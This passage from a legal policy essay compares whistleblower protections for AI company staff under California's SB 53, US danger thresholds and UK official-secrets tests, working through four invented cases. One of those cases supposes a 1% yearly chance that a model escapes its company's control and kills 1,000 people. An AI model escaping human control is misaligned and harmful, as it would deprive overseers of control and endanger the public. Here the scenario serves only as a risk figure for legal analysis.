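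The court considered the risk to a patient about to have surgery and did not add it up over all patients. Suppose, for illustration, that general anaesthesia raises the risk of a stroke from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000. At a hospital that performs 500 such operations a year, this means one extra stroke every two and a half years, so calling the danger low is understandable. Among a million patients, it means 800 extra strokes. Popular AI products have far more than a million users, and judges who look only at the risk to each user could miss a very large total harm.

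Another ruling makes it somewhat easier for workers to get a hearing. In the Federal Circuit's *Hessami v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2020), the chief pharmacist at a veterans' hospital had repeatedly criticised one doctor's prescribing of new hepatitis C drugs. A judge at the Board dismissed her case after considering the department's evidence. The appeals court ruled that the Board must use only the employee's allegations to decide whether a case can go forward, according to FedManager's *MSPB Must Determine Jurisdiction Over IRA Claims On Face Of Complainant’s Allegations*. An AI company employee in a similar position would not have to rebut the company's experts at the start, but would have to answer them later.

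Sayidali and colleagues argue that "substantial and specific danger" suits the uncertain risks of AI better than SB 53's threshold, partly because courts have not required a catastrophe. They are right that the phrase sets no minimum number of casualties. But *Chambers* and *Standley* show that judges also consider how likely the harm is and how soon it would happen, which AI staff often can't establish.

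A Californian company could cite *Chambers* against an employee who relied on SB 53, because that law also requires a "specific and substantial danger". The employee would have a good answer, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material", and a risk can be material without being probable.

### Four invented cases

Four examples show how much the result depends on the rule. Each involves an employee of the same AI company in California, in a job that SB 53 covers.

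- **The training method:** An engineer posts online a method that makes training a model 10% cheaper. Four rivals would each save about $50 million.
- **The misstated tests:** An employee gives the state Attorney General proof that a model failed 60 out of 1,000 tests for helping to build biological weapons. The company had published a figure of 6.
- **The rare accident:** An employee gives the Attorney General a well-supported internal estimate. Each year there is a 1% chance that a model will escape the company's control and cause an accident that kills 1,000 people.
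- **The slight harm:** An employee gives the Attorney General research showing that a chatbot feature slightly disturbs the sleep of all 10 million users. About 1 user in 100,000 becomes seriously ill each year as a result, or 100 people in all, but nobody can tell which illnesses the feature caused.

No British offence covers these disclosures, so the rules in the table are hypothetical ones of a similar kind for AI companies. "Damage" here means serious loss to the company or danger to the public, and excludes embarrassment or a fine for misconduct that the disclosure exposes. The fault element is the employee's belief that the disclosure would cause damage. The first four rules determine whether the company or the state can punish the employee, and the two danger thresholds determine whether the employee is protected from retaliation. The public interest defence applies to someone who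 would otherwise be liable.

| Rule | Training method | Misstated tests | Rare accident | Slight harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket rule | Punishable: no permission | Punishable: no permission | Punishable: no permission | Punishable: no permission |
| Damage test | Punishable: rivals are likely to use the method | Not punishable: a confidential report is unlikely to do damage | Not punishable: reporting the risk does not increase it | Not punishable: the feature does the harm, not the report |
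| Class test | Punishable: leaks of training methods usually help rivals | Depends on the class: "weapons test records" may be dangerous, "false results" less so | Depends on the class: some risk assessments describe weaknesses that attackers could use | Depends on the class: "unpublished product research" may be valuable to rivals |
| Fault element | Punishable if the engineer believed the company would lose heavily | Not punishable: the employee expected an investigation | Not punishable, unless the employee expected the file to reach attackers | Not punishable: the employee expected no damage |
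| SB 53 danger threshold | Not protected: reveals no danger | May not meet the threshold, but protected as a report of a false statement about catastrophic risk | Probably protected, if a 1% yearly risk is "material" | Not protected: no single incident |
| "Substantial and specific danger" | Not protected: reveals no danger | Uncertain: depends on what the 60 failures could lead to | Doubtful: grave, but improbable in any one year | Doubtful: already happening, but the risk to each user is tiny |
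| Public interest defence | Probably fails: exposes nothing the public needs to know | Probably succeeds: serious deception, suitable recipient | Probably succeeds: a court can weigh a small chance of great harm | Probably succeeds: a court can consider the total harm |

Rare accidents are the easiest case to misjudge. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties applies to the size of the incident, so an accident that would kill 1,000 people exceeds it, even if a 1% yearly chance means only 10 expected deaths a year. The open question is whether a 1% yearly risk is "material". Over ten years, the chance of at least one such accident is about 9.6%, and after 69 years an accident is more likely than not. If ten companies each ran the same risk independently, the chance of at least one accident among them would be about 9.6% in a single year, but each company's staff could report only their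 own company's 1% risk.

SB 53's threshold can also exclude a risk that kills more people on average. A product certain to kill 40 people in one accident every year would not meet the threshold, even though it would cause four times as many expected deaths as the rare accident.

One might therefore replace the casualty figure with a threshold of expected harm, say five deaths a year. The rare accident would pass easily. But if the company's experts gave estimates of its yearly chance ranging from 0.01% to 10%, the expected toll would range from 0.1 deaths to 100, and the employee's protection would depend on whose estimate the court believed. A claimed one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth would also pass, with eight expected deaths, although nobody could check that probability. Judges therefore have good reason to consider likelihood separately, but it would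 be more sensible for them to ask what the estimate is based on, such as escapes that engineers have seen in tests, than to require that the disaster be probable.

The slight harm causes twice as many serious illnesses each year as SB 53's casualty figure, but not in a single incident. This case would also test the reasoning in *Abrahamsen*. The employee could argue that the harm is happening now, which helped Chambers. The company would reply that each user's risk is tiny and that people sleep badly for many reasons.

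The damage test works well for the training method only because its definition of damage includes the company's own loss, which is large and falls on one victim. If the definition covered only harm to the public, as most definitions in the 1989 Act do, the prosecutor would have to show that publishing the method was likely to help someone build a dangerous model. That would be very hard to prove, and the engineer would probably be acquitted.

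The exclusion for embarrassment also matters. Suppose the employee who knew about the disturbed sleep had told a newspaper, and a million users had left. Without the exclusion, the company could claim its lost revenue as damage, and the employee would be in more trouble the more seriously the public took the warning.

### Class tests and how far they spread

A class test makes cases involving fragments of information or delayed harm much easier to prosecute. If an engineer makes a remark about the number of chips, the prosecutor only has to show that details of that kind usually help rivals when they leak, without tracing what a rival did with the remark.

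As with the 1989 Act's test for intelligence material, a prosecutor has a strong incentive to choose a wide class. In the three cases where the employee reported to the Attorney General, the employee could be punished under the class test but not under the damage test. If courts routinely accepted classes such as "internal safety records", the result would be close to a blanket rule.

Parliament tried to prevent this by limiting the class test to intelligence material. The Law Commission's 2017 paper nevertheless described the test as if it applied to the 1989 Act's damage offences in general, as the Campaign for Freedom of Information and ARTICLE 19 noticed. The mistake did not change the law, but the Law Commission made it after a year of work on the project.

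Supporters of class tests could reply that a legislature can define narrow classes itself, so that nobody has to argue about the class in court. For an AI company, the classes might be model weights, passwords and working instructions for weapons. But such a list is a short blanket rule, like the British offence of disclosing material from phone taps. It is easy to defend while every item is plainly dangerous. There is some reason to doubt that it would stay short, because Britain has added about 90 other disclosure offences since 1989.

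### What the speaker believed

A fault element is useful when harm is delayed, because a court can try the case promptly on what the speaker knew at the time, without waiting years to learn what harm the leak caused.

The choice of wording matters a great deal, though, and the Law Commission left it to Parliament. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that posting a certain file will help criminals. The engineer is not guilty if the offence requires a belief that disclosure "would" cause damage, but is guilty if it requires only knowledge that the file was "capable of" causing damage. The second wording would also make an official guilty for mentioning a faulty door lock, an example given by the Campaign for Freedom of Information and ARTICLE 19.

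Parliament could choose recklessness as a middle course, making a speaker guilty only for knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. This would suit the engineer's 5% better than either of the other wordings. But to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, the court would again have to assess how likely and how serious the harm was, and weigh that against the public interest in the disclosure.

A test based on what the discloser believed can also make it easier to convict the AI staff who worry most about the technology. They have often written the most about how it could go wrong, so a prosecutor would find plenty of evidence of their beliefs. A colleague who posted the same file without considering the harm would be safer. Requiring only "reasonable grounds" to expect damage would catch the careless colleague too, but the court would then need experts to explain what a sensible person should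 have expected, and on many AI risks those experts would disagree.

### Letting a court weigh the public interest

Under a public interest defence, a judge or jury can consider all four kinds of diffuse harm. They can weigh a small chance of disaster against how large the disaster would be, add up slight harms, and consider whether a fragment of information was worth passing on.

Under the Law Commission's 2020 proposal, the speaker would have to prove the defence on the balance of probabilities. The speaker would not have to prove that an accident was probable, so the defence could cover a warning about an accident with a 1% yearly chance. They would only have to show that the Attorney General ought to know about the risk and that they had disclosed it in an acceptable way.

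The Law Commission's 2017 paper considered three objections to such a defence: that it would make the law uncertain, put other people and national security at risk, and weaken trust between ministers and civil servants. The objection about trust is weaker for companies. In 2020 the Commission said that the public has an interest in civil servants being loyal to an elected government, and that a court would weigh that interest. AI company staff work for unelected managers, so a court should have less reason to count disloyalty against them. Managers might still tell their staff less if they feared that a jury would excuse a leak.

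Uncertainty, which also worried ministers in 1988, is the more serious problem, especially when experts dispute how great the danger is. The Law Commission did not define the public interest because it regarded that as a political question. Courts could in time make the defence more predictable, but Britain has averaged less than one official secrets prosecution a year since 1990, so precedents would build up slowly. Chambers needed about seven years to win under a law that was more specific than this defence.

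A legislature could reduce the problem by listing what the court should consider and by protecting anyone who reasonably believed, even if mistakenly, that the disclosure was in the public interest, as Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 does for most workers. But people who cannot afford a lawyer, or whose right to stay in the country depends on their job, may still not want to rely on a defence that a court will consider only after their employer has acted against them.

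### Controlling who receives the information

A law could instead depend on whom the worker told, and leave the recipient to assess the harm. It might protect any honest safety report made to one secure government office, without requiring that the danger be probable or threaten a minimum number of casualties.

Such a rule would suit diffuse harm because it would protect reports of the misstated tests, the rare accident and the slight harm without anyone having to calculate expected deaths. The office could also collect separate signs of trouble, like those at OpenAI, that a danger threshold might discourage staff from reporting.

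The Institute for Law & AI points to partial precedents in US federal laws on railways and road transport, which require agencies to set up procedures for reporting "security problems, deficiencies, or vulnerabilities". That description includes no casualty figure. For AI, the institute suggested that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security receive such reports, provided the bureau kept collecting security information from developers.

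The Whistleblower Protection Act takes nearly the opposite approach. According to the Congressional Research Service, it protects civil servants who speak to anyone, including the press, unless a statute specifically forbids the disclosure or the information is officially secret for reasons of defence or foreign affairs. The danger threshold is therefore the main test for separating disclosures that deserve protection from those that do not, which may be one reason judges apply it strictly. A law that protected only reports to a secure office could set a much lower threshold, because an unfounded report would take up some of an official's time but would not make a company's secrets public.

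This approach then depends on the office, which would need engineers who can understand the evidence. It would also have to guard the secrets of every major AI company, which would make it an obvious target for spies. It might receive many trivial complaints. Requiring reports to concern safety and to give facts should remove some of these, but a badly staffed office could still miss the important report among the rest.

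The office also needs the power to act. The Law Commission proposed a commissioner for official secrets who could compel departments to cooperate and would decide how much of the findings to publish, so that neither the worker nor the department made that decision. An office without such powers might accept the report of a 1% yearly risk as correct but be unable to make the company reduce it.

If the office fails to act on a well-founded warning, the worker has nobody else it is safe to tell. The EU directive addresses this by letting workers go public in some cases, including imminent danger. Courts then have to decide what counts as imminent danger, and slow or improbable harms are again the hardest to fit within that exception. A rule that protects reports to a secure office also would not cover the engineer who posted the training method publicly, so a legislature would still have to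 decide whether to punish that disclosure without proof of damage.
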